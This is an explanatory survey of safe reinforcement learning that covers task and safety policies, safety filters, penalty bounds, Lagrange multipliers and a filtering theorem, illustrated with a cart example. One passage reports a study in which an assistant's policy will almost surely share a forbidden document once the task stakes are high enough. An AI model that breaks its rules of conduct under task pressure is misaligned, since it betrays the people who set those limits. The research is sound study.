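# Conflicts between task reward and safety reward when a task policy and a safety policy are trained together

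## What the two policies are and how their rewards come into conflict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A robot that learns this way can damage itself or hurt someone, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning add the aim of avoiding failure. One family of designs uses a separate learner for each aim. A *task policy* learns to earn task reward, a *safety policy* learns to avoid failure, and a rule decides which policy's action the machine carries out. Both policies learn in the same environment, often at the same time, and their rewards can conflict.

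### Basic terms

A cart on a straight track illustrates the basic terms. Its *state*, the information that determines what can happen next, is its position p and speed v. Its *action* at each time step is an acceleration between -1 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network. After each step, the environment returns a *reward*, a numerical score for that step.

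The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future, so with a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its size. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. A *Q-function* also takes the next action as an input, and its outputs are called *Q-values*.

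*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this cart as the simplest test of its method. The cart must keep p between -1 and 1, but its task reward is highest at p = 2. (The paper's version has a second peak at p = -2, which doesn't affect this example.) The reward at each step is minus the distance to the peak, so a cart at rest receives -1 per step at p = 1 and 0 at p = 2. The task reward does not discourage crossing the limit, so a separate *safety reward* does, for instance by giving -1 for every step spent outside.

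### Failure, irrecoverable and safe states

The *failure set* contains the states that the designer says the system must never enter. For the cart, these are all states with p above 1 or below -1. The cart cannot stop at once, so it must start braking before it reaches a limit. Maximum braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2. At p = 0.5 with v = 1, the cart needs a distance of 0.5 and has exactly that much left, so it can stop at the limit. At p = 0.6 with v = 1, it needs 0.5 but has only 0.4. This state is *irrecoverable* because, although the cart has not failed yet, even under full braking it crosses the limit about 0.55 time units later at a speed of about 0.45. The *safe set* contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. For a cart moving right within its limits, this means p + v²/2 ≤ 1.

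Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, divide states in the same way and give the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb. Other papers use the words differently. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use "safe set" for all states that currently break no limit, so their safe set includes p = 0.6 with v = 1. They define a policy's "feasible set" as the states from which that policy stays within the limits.

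Tying the set to a policy matters in training because a half-trained safety policy cannot save the cart from every state that a perfect one could. If the policy has only learned to brake at half strength, its stopping distance is v² instead of v²/2, so at speed 1 it can stop the cart in time only from p = 0 or earlier. A cart at p = 0.5 with the same speed is still in the safe set, but this policy will not stop it in time.

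In the best safe behaviour, the cart starts at rest from p = 0, accelerates fully until it reaches p = 0.5 at speed 1, then immediately brakes fully and stops at p = 1. An optimal controller therefore runs along the edge of the safe set, where a small error in estimating that edge causes a failure.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement trains one policy on both rewards. The designer can add the safety reward to the task reward with a fixed weight, or pose a *constrained problem*, which is to maximize expected task return while keeping expected safety cost under a set budget. Designers often solve the constrained problem with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on safety cost that rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. As Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG*, such a budget limits only the average cost, so unsafe events can still occur.

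The task policy proposes an action, and a learned function called the *safety critic* estimates how safe that action is in the current state. If the estimate is on the unsafe side of a *threshold*, a switch executes the safety policy's action instead, which counts as one *override*. This mechanism is called a *safety filter*. RECREG, a current example, trains a task policy and a backup policy simultaneously. It lets the task policy's action through only if the estimated probability of ever failing afterwards, with the backup policy in control, is low enough. For the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 1, the switch would replace a proposed +1 with -1. The task policy therefore learns in a *filtered environment*, in which proposing full acceleration at that point slows the cart down.

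A second policy can also edit the first one's action instead of replacing it. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) describes a system called SEditor, in which the editor receives the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction. The system doubles the correction, adds it to the proposed action and clips the result to the allowed range. The doubling lets the editor turn full acceleration into full braking. The right correction is usually close to zero, which makes it easier to learn.

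Designers also choose when the filter operates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three patterns. A filter added only at deployment is simple, but the policy may never have learned to act safely. A filter that runs during training makes exploration safer, but the policy may come to rely on it. A third pattern includes the filter's corrections or a safety loss in the training signal, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

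The two-policy idea took shape between 2017 and 2022. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that brought the robot back to its starting state. If the reset policy's Q-value for a proposed action was too low, the reset policy took over before the robot executed it. For *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person blocked an agent's catastrophic actions in Atari games for about four and a half hours, and a classifier was then trained to imitate the person. The recovery policy in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) doesn't have to return to the starting state, only to a nearby state that the safety critic rates as safe. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020), the safety policy never acts, and a loss term pulls the task policy's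 action probabilities towards the safety policy's. DESTA (Mguni and colleagues, 2021) added a separate controller that chooses between the two policies, and SEditor (2022) introduced the learned correction of the task policy's actions.

### Opposed actions at the boundary

The conflict is most visible where the filter starts to override the task policy. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a simulated robot with an obstacle between it and its target. The task policy drives the robot straight toward the target, and therefore toward the obstacle. Near the obstacle, the recovery policy takes over and backs the robot away until the risk estimate falls, and then the task policy drives it forward again. The robot keeps moving back and forth at the boundary and never goes around the obstacle. Wang et al. call this the adversarial phenomenon and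 found that it can persist even after the policies have converged, so longer training may not fix it.

They also describe the opposite case, where the obstacle is behind the robot and the target is in front. Moving away from danger is then also progress on the task, so the overrides help. In the cart example, whether the two policies conflict depends on where the target is. When the task reward is highest at p = 2, they disagree every time the cart is at the right-hand limit. If the peak is at p = 0 instead and the safety policy stays the same, both policies push the cart back towards the middle.

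The cart and the robot lose task reward for different reasons, though. No route leads the cart safely to p = 2, so the safety limit itself accounts for most of the reward it forgoes. The robot does have a safe route, but the back-and-forth keeps it from finding it. To address this, Wang and colleagues give the task policy an extra reward, in risky states only, for proposing something close to the recovery action. This puts a safety term back into the task policy's objective, which the separation was supposed to avoid.

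### Opposed updates to one set of parameters

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps along the *gradient*, the direction that most increases an objective. A policy with two objectives has two gradients. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines them as conflicting when the inner product of the reward gradient and the cost gradient is positive, which means that a small step along the reward gradient also raises the safety cost.

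A theorem in the same paper gives a reason to expect that the conflict will not fade as the policy improves. If the number of states and actions is finite, and every policy that is best for the task alone exceeds the safety budget, then every policy that is best within the budget uses all of it. If such a policy left some of the budget unused, one could mix in a small share of the behaviour of an unrestricted optimum. Reward and cost both change in proportion to the share, so a small enough share would raise the reward and still respect the budget, which means the original policy was not the best. A cart on a finite grid meets the conditions, since its unrestricted optimum goes to p = 2. If the budget allows some time outside the limits, the best policy will use that time. Under the usual smoothness conditions, the gradients of reward and cost point in exactly the same direction at such an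 optimum, so the conflict is complete at the point training is meant to reach.

Several methods try to reconcile the reward and safety gradients within one policy. Hao and colleagues remove the component of each update that opposes the other, and prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, every conflicting update then improves both task return and safety. In an emergency-braking problem, their policy stayed safe on all tested states and came within 1.05 percent of the optimum on average. So a single policy can still succeed when the gradients conflict, but if they are exactly opposite, removing the opposing component leaves no update. The conflict seems to waste much of the training in other constrained methods. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that the updates of two such methods, CPO and C-TRPO, mostly lay at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed partly against it, a sign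 that both spent considerable time getting back under the cost limit.

Yu and colleagues give another reason to separate the learners. Reaching a goal usually requires looking many steps ahead, whereas avoiding an obstacle may require looking only a few, so a separate safety learner may learn faster. Using two sets of parameters also keeps the safety term out of the task policy's updates. SEditor trains its editor to raise safety while limiting the loss of task value that its edits cause, and Zhang and colleagues train their filter to lower predicted harm while staying close to the proposed action. Both designs therefore still need a weight between two terms, but in training the filter rather than the task policy.

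### Shared data

The two policies have separate parameters and rewards, but they learn from the same stream of experience, and each affects the data the other learns from. Sue and colleagues train both policies on the same episodes but give each its own *replay buffer*, a store of past steps used for training. A gate stops adding steps to the safety policy's buffer once the system enters the unsafe region, while the task policy's buffer keeps filling until the episode ends.

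The filter can help the task policy learn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports experiments in which a filter with strict guarantees sped up learning by removing unsafe proposals and concentrating the data on safe and productive runs. Learning is harder when the filter is also still learning, because the same proposal in the same state can lead to a different result after each filter update. Zhang and colleagues therefore hold the filter fixed while they update the task policy.

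After an override, either the proposed action or the executed one can be recorded for training. If the task policy proposes +1 and the cart executes -1, a task policy trained only on the executed action never learns what its proposal leads to and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel these steps with the proposed action when they train the task policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends training the critic on the executed action, since otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never happened. Relabelling suits the task policy because, with overrides in place, proposing +1 does lead to braking. A safety critic needs the executed action because it has to judge what an action would do without an override, and relabelled data would teach it that accelerating towards the limit is harmless.

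The task policy's effect on the safety policy is more dangerous than the reverse. A safety critic can place its threshold correctly only if it has examples from both sides of the line, such as p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 at speed 1, and a system that works well almost never produces examples like p = 0.6. Failures will eventually correct a critic that is too lax, but when the critic is too strict, the filter keeps the system out of the safe states needed to correct it.

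Failures that the critic was trained on can also lose their influence. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that a single policy can drift back towards failures once they drop out of the replay buffer, because the network's updates no longer discourage them. Saunders and colleagues saw this in the game Pong, where an agent that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but had no blocker, never stopped causing them. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, note that a separate safety critic has the same weakness. As a walking robot's policy improves, the critic's data can shift towards safe samples until it no longer recognizes earlier kinds of failure.

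Training a safety critic only on the safety policy's own careful behaviour does not help, because the critic is then rarely trained on the task-like actions it must later evaluate, as *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains. The safety policy itself can also have too little training. In a pole-balancing test in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), every failure happened while the safety policy was in control. The switch to it had come too late, in states where it had apparently had little training.

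Researchers therefore deliberately include dangerous situations in training. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe samples in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. Thananjeyan and colleagues begin with recorded examples of violations. *SafeExplorer* (2026) starts its recovery policy from heavily randomized states that imitate the mistakes of a task policy that is still learning, and *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) queries its filter about made-up states in which agents are heading for a wall or each other. On real robots, where practice near failure does damage, *SEVI* (2026) learns recovery from demonstrations.

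Zhang and colleagues normally let the backup policy control some of the training rollouts, so that the critic also learns from that policy's actions. When they replaced those rollouts with ordinary filtered ones, the share of safe episodes on the cart fell from 100 percent to an average of 83.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 27.92. With three training runs per method, two perfect runs and one at about 52 percent would give almost exactly this spread.

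## Proofs about penalties: how large they must be and when no weight works

Before adding a second policy, a designer can try to resolve the conflict within a single reward by subtracting a penalty for failure from the task reward. If the penalty is too small, the best policy fails whenever failing gives more total reward. Researchers have proved how large the penalty must be to rule out avoidable failure in several kinds of system. If the designer accepts some risk, no fixed penalty solves certain simple problems.

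### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a bound on the penalty C for deterministic systems, in which the current state and action fix the next state. Each step outside the failure set brings a task reward between r_min and r_max. A system that enters the failure set stays there and receives -C at every step. The penalty must be large enough to make the safe course better even in the worst case, where the unsafe course earns r_max at every step until it fails and the safe course earns only r_min forever.

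Suppose that after any unsafe action the system fails within H steps, whatever it does next, and write γ for the discount factor. A constant reward r received forever has a return of r/(1 - γ). The unsafe action brings at most r_max for H steps and then -C forever, so its return is at most

[r_max(1 - γ^H) - Cγ^H] / (1 - γ).

After a safe action, some course avoids failure forever, so the best return is at least r_min/(1 - γ). The safe action is always better if the first of these returns is below the second, and solving for C gives

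C > (r_max - r_min)/γ^H - r_max.

For task rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound grows quickly with the delay:

| Longest delay before failure, H | Penalty per step, C | Equivalent single charge at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | 170 |
| 1,000 steps | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

In the first row, ten steps of reward 1 have a discounted value of 9.56, as does a penalty of 10.57 incurred ten steps later. Any larger penalty gives the unsafe action a negative net return. With a delay of 1,000 steps, discounting shrinks the penalty by a factor of about 23,000. For the same delay, raising γ to 0.999 would reduce the required C to 1.7.

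The cart must stay between -1 and 1, but its task reward is highest at 2. Inside the limits, the reward ranges from -3 to -1. An irrecoverable cart can delay failure for at most 2 time units, so if it acts 20 times per time unit, H is 40 and C must exceed about 4. This is more than necessary, because a safe cart can always drive to the right-hand limit and lose only 1 per step. But C must be at least 1. Otherwise, crossing the limit would lose less reward than waiting at it, and the best policy would be to fail. This can happen whenever task rewards are negative and failure ends the episode.

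Designers rarely know H. Thomas and colleagues train several neural networks to predict the next state, simulate 10 steps ahead, and recompute C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. Their guarantee extends to imperfect predictions if the set of predicted states always contains the true one and the planner assumes the worst state in the set. The algorithm they tested differs slightly from the one they proved safe. It averages over the predictions, because assuming the worst state seemed to hold back exploration.

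Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to systems with random outcomes. An action counts as safe if the chance of ever failing, with the best behaviour afterwards, is below some limit δ. Every other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting bound on C makes sense only if qγ^H is larger than δ. This is possible when there is a gap in risk between safe and unsafe actions, so their remark that q cannot exceed δ, in which case no penalty would work, is too strong. Suppose every action either carries a risk below 10 percent or leads to failure within ten steps at least 90 percent of the time. Then δ is 0.1, q is 0.9, and any C above 0.26 is enough. Where risks vary smoothly, there is no such gap, and the argument does not give a sufficient penalty.

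### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

A designer who doesn't know the exact bound might choose a very large penalty to be safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that this does no harm in principle for deterministic systems. In its version, the penalty applies once, when the system enters the failure set. If every irrecoverable state leads to failure within some fixed time limit, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and earns as much task return as any safe policy can.

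A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whatever the penalty is. Raising the penalty lowers only the returns of policies that fail. Once all of those returns are below the best safe policy's return, the optimal policy is the safe policy with the highest task return.

The minimum penalty depends on how much task reward the policy can collect in irrecoverable states. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot loses 1 per unit of time while it is on a shelf, gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, and breaks when it hits the ground. It can also take up to 5 time units to walk to the far end of the shelf, where the reward is 0. With their settings and a fall of 1 time unit, their formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4. A fall of 5 time units would raise it to about 295. They advise penalizing the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. If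 the robot is penalized when it leaves the shelf, a penalty of 2 is enough, however long the fall takes.

A second example shows that enriching a task reward, a common way to speed up learning, can raise the penalty needed for safety. A simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded it only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero made the optimal policy safe. The minimum penalty rose to 111 when they gave a reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed, which also rewards a satellite that is passing through too fast to stop. It was 136 when they instead subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, because some safe states then had lower values than irrecoverable ones.

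Requiring a limit on the time to failure rules out some systems. For example, if a motor is too weak to hold a pole beyond a certain angle, a pole that starts just past that angle takes longer to fall the closer it starts to it, with no upper limit on the time. Massiani and colleagues reply that smooth models often predict unlimited delays where real systems fail promptly.

They also warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. With a penalty of 2.3 million, for instance, a neural network would have to output values of at most 100 on one side of the safe set's boundary and in the negative millions on the other. An error in fitting one side affects the other, so the proof no longer applies. Whether any finite penalty makes a neural-network policy safe was an open question when they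 wrote.

Many learning algorithms, including the one that Thomas and colleagues build on, reward the policy for varying its actions, so every action keeps a nonzero probability, even the fatal ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends a weaker form of the theorem to such algorithms. It shows that a large enough penalty makes the policy safe to within any chosen tolerance, but that no penalty makes it perfectly safe.

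*The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent and its human overseer, proves exact safety for random policies, but only if every unsafe policy breaks the rules by at least some minimum expected amount. The required penalty is inversely proportional to that minimum. If asking and overseeing reduce reward by up to 1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the minimum is 0.01, the penalty must exceed 10,000. If unsafe policies can come arbitrarily close to being safe, the proof gives no finite penalty.

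No penalty helps if the task has no safe solution. *The Weakest Link* (2026) makes this point for language models trained with a penalty that grows without bound. If the designer caps worst-case cost below what any policy can achieve, every policy ends up with a return of minus infinity, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between policies.

### When chance can cause failure

If outcomes are random, even the best policy may sometimes fail, so the natural aim is to make failure as unlikely as possible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (*ROSARL*, 2023) look for the penalty that achieves this whatever the task reward is. They study undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal state or an unsafe state.

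The *Minmax penalty* depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach an end state, over all starting states and all policies that eventually reach one. The controllability K measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of failure. Any two policies have a state in which their chances of avoiding failure differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. K is 1 in a deterministic task and 0 if actions have no influence on failure. The penalty for entering an unsafe state must exceed (r_max - r_min)D/K and must also be worse than the lowest ordinary reward.

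In the chain-walk example, each step has a reward of −1. From the start, one action leads straight to the unsafe state, and the other leads to the goal in two steps. If the penalty for the unsafe state is no larger than the penalty for an ordinary step, the policy loses less reward by failing than by reaching the goal. The penalty for the unsafe state must exceed 2, as the formula gives for D = 2 and K = 1.

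Now suppose each action has the other's effect with some slip probability, and the walker gets stuck in the middle state with the same probability at each step. At a slip probability of 0.4, the safer action avoids the unsafe state 60 percent of the time and the other action 40 percent. K is therefore 0.2 and the Minmax penalty is 10, but calculating the returns directly shows that 2.7 is enough. At a slip probability of 0.9, the walker takes ten steps on average to leave the middle state, so failing early saves a lot of time. The penalty must then exceed 11. The Minmax formula gives 12.5, while the diameter alone gives 10, which is too small.

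A penalty below the Minmax value can still be enough, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any such penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. In the chain walk with a slip probability of 0.4, the safer action is optimal at a penalty of 5, which is half the Minmax value. In their own plots, the formula without the diameter also still gives safe policies near a slip probability of 0.5. The Minmax penalty is better read as always sufficient and often larger than necessary.

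Penalties larger than necessary also slowed learning in the tests. D and K are impractical to compute for large systems, so the algorithm instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest value estimates seen so far in training.

### Lagrange multipliers and duality

All of these proofs push the risk as low as it will go, whereas a constrained problem allows some expected cost. For a given Lagrange multiplier λ, one looks for the policy that maximizes

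task return - λ × (expected cost - budget).

When λ is fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward at each step is the task reward minus λ times the cost, and the budget only adds a constant.

If a policy stays within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so this expression is at least as large as the policy's task return. For each λ, the expression's maximum over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best task return within the budget. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the *duality gap* is the difference between that bound and the true optimum.

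*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget. For neural-network policies a gap can remain, but it shrinks as the network can represent policies more accurately. The result seems to reduce safe learning to finding the best λ, fixing it, and training a single policy on the combined reward.

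### Why the best weight can still give the wrong policy

An example with one decision shows what goes wrong. A risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget for expected cost is 0.25. If the policy takes the risky action with probability x, its expected reward and expected cost are both x, so the best policy within the budget takes the risky action with probability 0.25.

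With a fixed weight λ on cost, the combined reward is 1 - λ for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. The best policy always takes the risky action if λ is below 1 and never takes it if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, both actions and every mixture of them are equally good. Solving the dual problem gives λ = 1 and an upper bound of 0.25, which is exactly the best return the constraint allows. But at that weight, always taking the risky action earns the same combined reward as taking it a quarter of the time, so the learner can't determine from the weight which policy to choose.

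Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show where their theorem stops applying. If the budget in the example were zero, the best policy would be never to take the risk, and every weight above 1 would produce it. With a budget of 0.25, none of those weights works. A heavy weight pushes the policy to the end of the range, where it never takes the risk. That is the best policy under a ban, but under a budget the best policy can be in the middle of the range.

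The duality theorem doesn't cover a complete ban, since no policy can have a cost below zero. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the best multiplier by taking any policy with room to spare in the budget and dividing the return it gives up by the amount of room it leaves. In the example, never taking the risk gives up 0.25 of the return and leaves 0.25 of the budget unused, so the best multiplier is at most 1. Under a ban, no policy leaves any room, so this formula gives no bound and a guarantee has to come from somewhere else, such as the limit on the time to failure.

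*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a less artificial case. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region that connects them. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each region solves the problem. With fixed weights, the best policy either stays in one of the first two regions forever or spends half its time in the connecting region, the most that its moves allow. If all the weights are equal, every policy is optimal, so the weights again don't pick out one that solves the problem.

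Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief that the right weights are enough the "scalarization fallacy". The belief can fail because a problem with one fixed reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, while a constrained problem may have only randomized ones. In that case, the right policy can be optimal under a fixed weight only if it ties with other policies.

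A fixed weight does work in some problems. Suppose a car chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, with reward v, safety cost v² and a budget of 0.25 for that cost. The best speed within the budget is 0.5. With a weight of 1, the combined reward v - v² is highest only at that speed. The cost rises faster as speed increases, which gives the combined reward a single peak. In the example with two actions, the combined reward changes by the same amount with each extra unit of risk, so it has no peak in between.

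Moskovitz and colleagues name another exception, for budgets close to the lowest or highest possible cost. This matters for safety because a limit on the chance of ever failing can require a very small average budget. Paternain and colleagues calculate that for a policy to have a 95 percent chance of staying safe through all 100 steps of an episode, its expected share of unsafe steps must be at most 0.05 percent, since a failed episode may contain only one unsafe step. Under such a budget, training with a heavy fixed penalty may produce a policy close to the best one.

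### Weights that move and penalties on the excess

Designers usually let the multiplier λ change during training. In the example with two actions, suppose that λ changes after each round by 0.1 times the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. A risky round raises λ by 0.075 and a safe round lowers it by 0.025. Once λ is near 1, the learner takes the risk once, plays safe three times, and repeats this cycle. On average it takes the risk exactly a quarter of the time, although its policy in each round is either to always take the risk or to never take it.

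Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works in general. If some policy exceeds every requirement by some margin and the learner finds the best policy for each λ, the long-run averages meet all the requirements, and the shortfall in task return is at most proportional to the step size. But the guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies, and the single policy left when training stops may be far from the right one. They therefore make λ an input to the policy and keep updating λ after deployment.

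Switching between risky and safe phases meets an average budget, but it may not be safe enough for a machine that can do serious damage in a single risky phase. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker switched between walking normally and lying on the ground.

Ding and colleagues prove that the policy itself can converge if the objective includes a small bonus for random actions. In the example with two actions, a bonus weighted at 0.1 makes the combined reward peak at a single probability of taking the risk, and a weight of 1.11 on cost puts that peak at a quarter. They also prove convergence for a second method, which omits the bonus and corrects each update using the previous gradient, as ReLOAD does. With a slightly stricter constraint, either method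 can end on a policy that stays within budget.

Another solution is to keep the weight fixed but apply it only to cost above the budget. In the example, the objective becomes x minus λ times the amount by which x exceeds 0.25. For any λ above 1, the best choice is x = 0.25. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its own penalty method has the same solutions as the constrained problem when the weight is at least the largest optimal multiplier.

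*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a method for training language models, gives a bound on the penalty weight that doesn't require knowing the multiplier. A weight equal to the highest possible return divided by ε keeps the excess below ε. For an excess of at most 0.01 in the example, this formula gives a weight of 100, but only 1 is needed.

The shape of the penalty also affects how large the weight must be. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. With a squared penalty, the best policy in the example takes the risk 30 percent of the time at a weight of 10 and still takes it 25.5 percent of the time at a weight of 100.

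These results are consistent with the failure of fixed weights, because a penalty on the excess is not a reward for a single step. Whether a risky action is penalized depends on how often the policy takes risks overall. The learner must therefore estimate the policy's average cost, and an error in that estimate can turn the penalty on or off at the wrong time.

### Task rewards that grow after the weight is fixed

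Even under a complete ban, how well a penalty works depends on the designer's estimate of how much reward the task can offer. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a result for the case where that reward has no upper limit. In its model, an AI agent chooses between an action that completes its task and one that follows a rule of conduct. The policy scores each action by multiplying what is at stake by a fixed weight, with separate weights for the task and the rule. The larger the difference between the scores, the more likely the policy is to take the higher-scoring action.

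If the weight on the task is above zero, the probability that the policy breaks the rule rises with the task stakes and approaches 1, however important the rule is. Brennan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that should never share a certain document but will almost surely share it if the request is urgent enough. Setting the task weight to zero prevents this, but the policy then chooses the task at most half the time, even when completing it is clearly right.

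Brennan and colleagues also simulated an environment of 144 situations, in 60 of which people never reward the task action. They chose the two weights that best fitted the whole environment. With rule stakes of 2.5, the resulting policy would break the rule more often than not once the task stakes passed 3.4, and it had a 29 percent chance of doing so even at 3, the highest task stakes in the environment. At those same stakes, a policy that instead counted how often people had rewarded each action in each situation broke the rule about 0.7 percent of the time. Its choice didn't depend on the task stakes, but it had no counts to use in a situation it had never encountered.

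This is compatible with the proofs that a finite penalty is enough, because those proofs fix the range of task rewards before choosing the penalty. In the bound of Thomas and colleagues, a penalty C of 0.11 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1 and a delay of ten steps. If task rewards later reach up to 10 per step, C must exceed 1.06, and the old penalty no longer guarantees safety. A larger task reward cannot override a safety filter with a fixed threshold, provided that the filter's safety critic learns from the safety reward alone.

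## Proofs about the safety policy's reward and the threshold drawn from it

A filter with a fixed threshold works only if the safety critic's values for safe and irrecoverable states fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For the cart at speed 1, the critic has to separate p = 0.5 from p = 0.6. The safety policy's reward determines these values. For this reward, designers have used a penalty that grows with time, the smallest distance to failure along the way, and the probability of ever failing.

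### A penalty that grows with time

In the method of Sue and colleagues, the safety policy's reward at step t of an episode depends on where the step starts and ends:

- A step that stays outside the failure set earns l(x), a number above 0 and at most 1 that grows with the distance from failure. For the cart, this can be 1 - |p|.
- A step that enters the failure set earns -1/(γ^t(1 - γ)).
- A step inside the failure set earns -1.

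Dividing the penalty for failure by γ^t cancels the discounting, so every failure lowers the return measured from the start of the episode by 1/(1 - γ), however late it comes. The positive rewards could add up to at most this amount if they continued forever, so the rewards a policy collects before failing can never outweigh the penalty.

The sign of the value follows in each region. From a safe state, some course avoids failure and earns a positive reward at every step, so the value is above 0. From an irrecoverable state at step t, suppose the system lasts n more steps before the one that enters the failure set. Those n steps earn at most (1 - γ^n)/(1 - γ). The penalty, discounted over the n steps, comes to 1/(γ^t(1 - γ)), which is at least 1/(1 - γ). The value is therefore at most

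(1 - γ^n)/(1 - γ) - 1/(1 - γ) = -γ^n/(1 - γ),

which is negative for every delay n. Inside the failure set, every reward is -1, so the value is negative there too.

A fixed penalty does not have this property. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step and a failure after 100 steps, the discounted rewards total 63 and a fixed penalty of 100 is discounted to 37, so the doomed state has a value of about +27 and looks safe. The growing penalty has reached 273 by then, which is discounted to 100, so the state has a value of about -37. The fixed penalty needed grows with the delay before failure, as in the bounds for a single policy.

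### The filtering theorem

The filter executes the task policy's action if that action's safety Q-value is above 0. Otherwise, it executes the action with the highest safety Q-value. Sue and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, a system in a safe state will still be in a safe state after the next step. By induction, a system that starts an episode in a safe state remains in safe states throughout it.

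An action taken in a safe state has a positive Q-value if it leads to another safe state, because it earns a positive reward and the next state has a positive value. If it leads anywhere else, every continuation consists of some rewards followed by the penalty, so its Q-value is negative by the bound above. The actions with positive Q-values are therefore exactly the ones that keep the system safe. Every safe state has at least one such action, so the filter always has a safe action to execute.

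The published proof differs in assuming that a step's reward is negative whenever the next state is not safe. However, a step from a safe state into an irrecoverable one still earns l(x). Summing the rewards up to the failure repairs the argument.

The theorem holds for any task policy, however it was trained, and the filter overrides only actions that would leave the safe set.

### What the growing penalty costs

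With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the first step, 746 at step 200 and about 2.3 million at step 1,000. Sue and colleagues therefore cap the length of training episodes. A discount factor closer to 1 also slows the penalty's growth. With γ = 0.999, the penalty at step 1,000 is about 2,700.

The safety critic also needs the time as an input, because the same position and speed have different values at different times. A system that earns 1 per step and fails after 100 more steps has a value of -37 at the start of an episode and -210 at step 100. Sue and colleagues give a lower limit for irrecoverable states, which is -199 here, but it holds only at step 0. Without the time as an input, a critic can only learn an average of the penalties given for the same transition. That average works like a fixed penalty, so the sign of the critic's output is no longer reliable. Sue and colleagues include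 time in the state in their theory, but they list only two angles and their rates of change as inputs for their soft-robot test.

Because episode length is capped, their reward still relies on a form of the assumption that irrecoverable states lead to failure within a known time, although they present it as free of that assumption. A failure due after the last step incurs no penalty. For example, a cart at p = 0.6 and v = 1 with ten steps left has a positive value, because at 20 steps per time unit it crosses the limit just after the episode ends. For a machine that runs longer than an episode, one could always query the critic as if the time were 0. If the critic's values are exact, this is safe when every irrecoverable state leads to failure in fewer steps than the cap.

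### Thresholds for learned values

Sue and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds when the values are only approximate, and they recommend raising the threshold above 0. How much this helps depends on the size of the error. If every learned Q-value is within δ of the true one, and the filter accepts only task actions with learned values above δ, then every accepted action has a true value above 0 and is safe.

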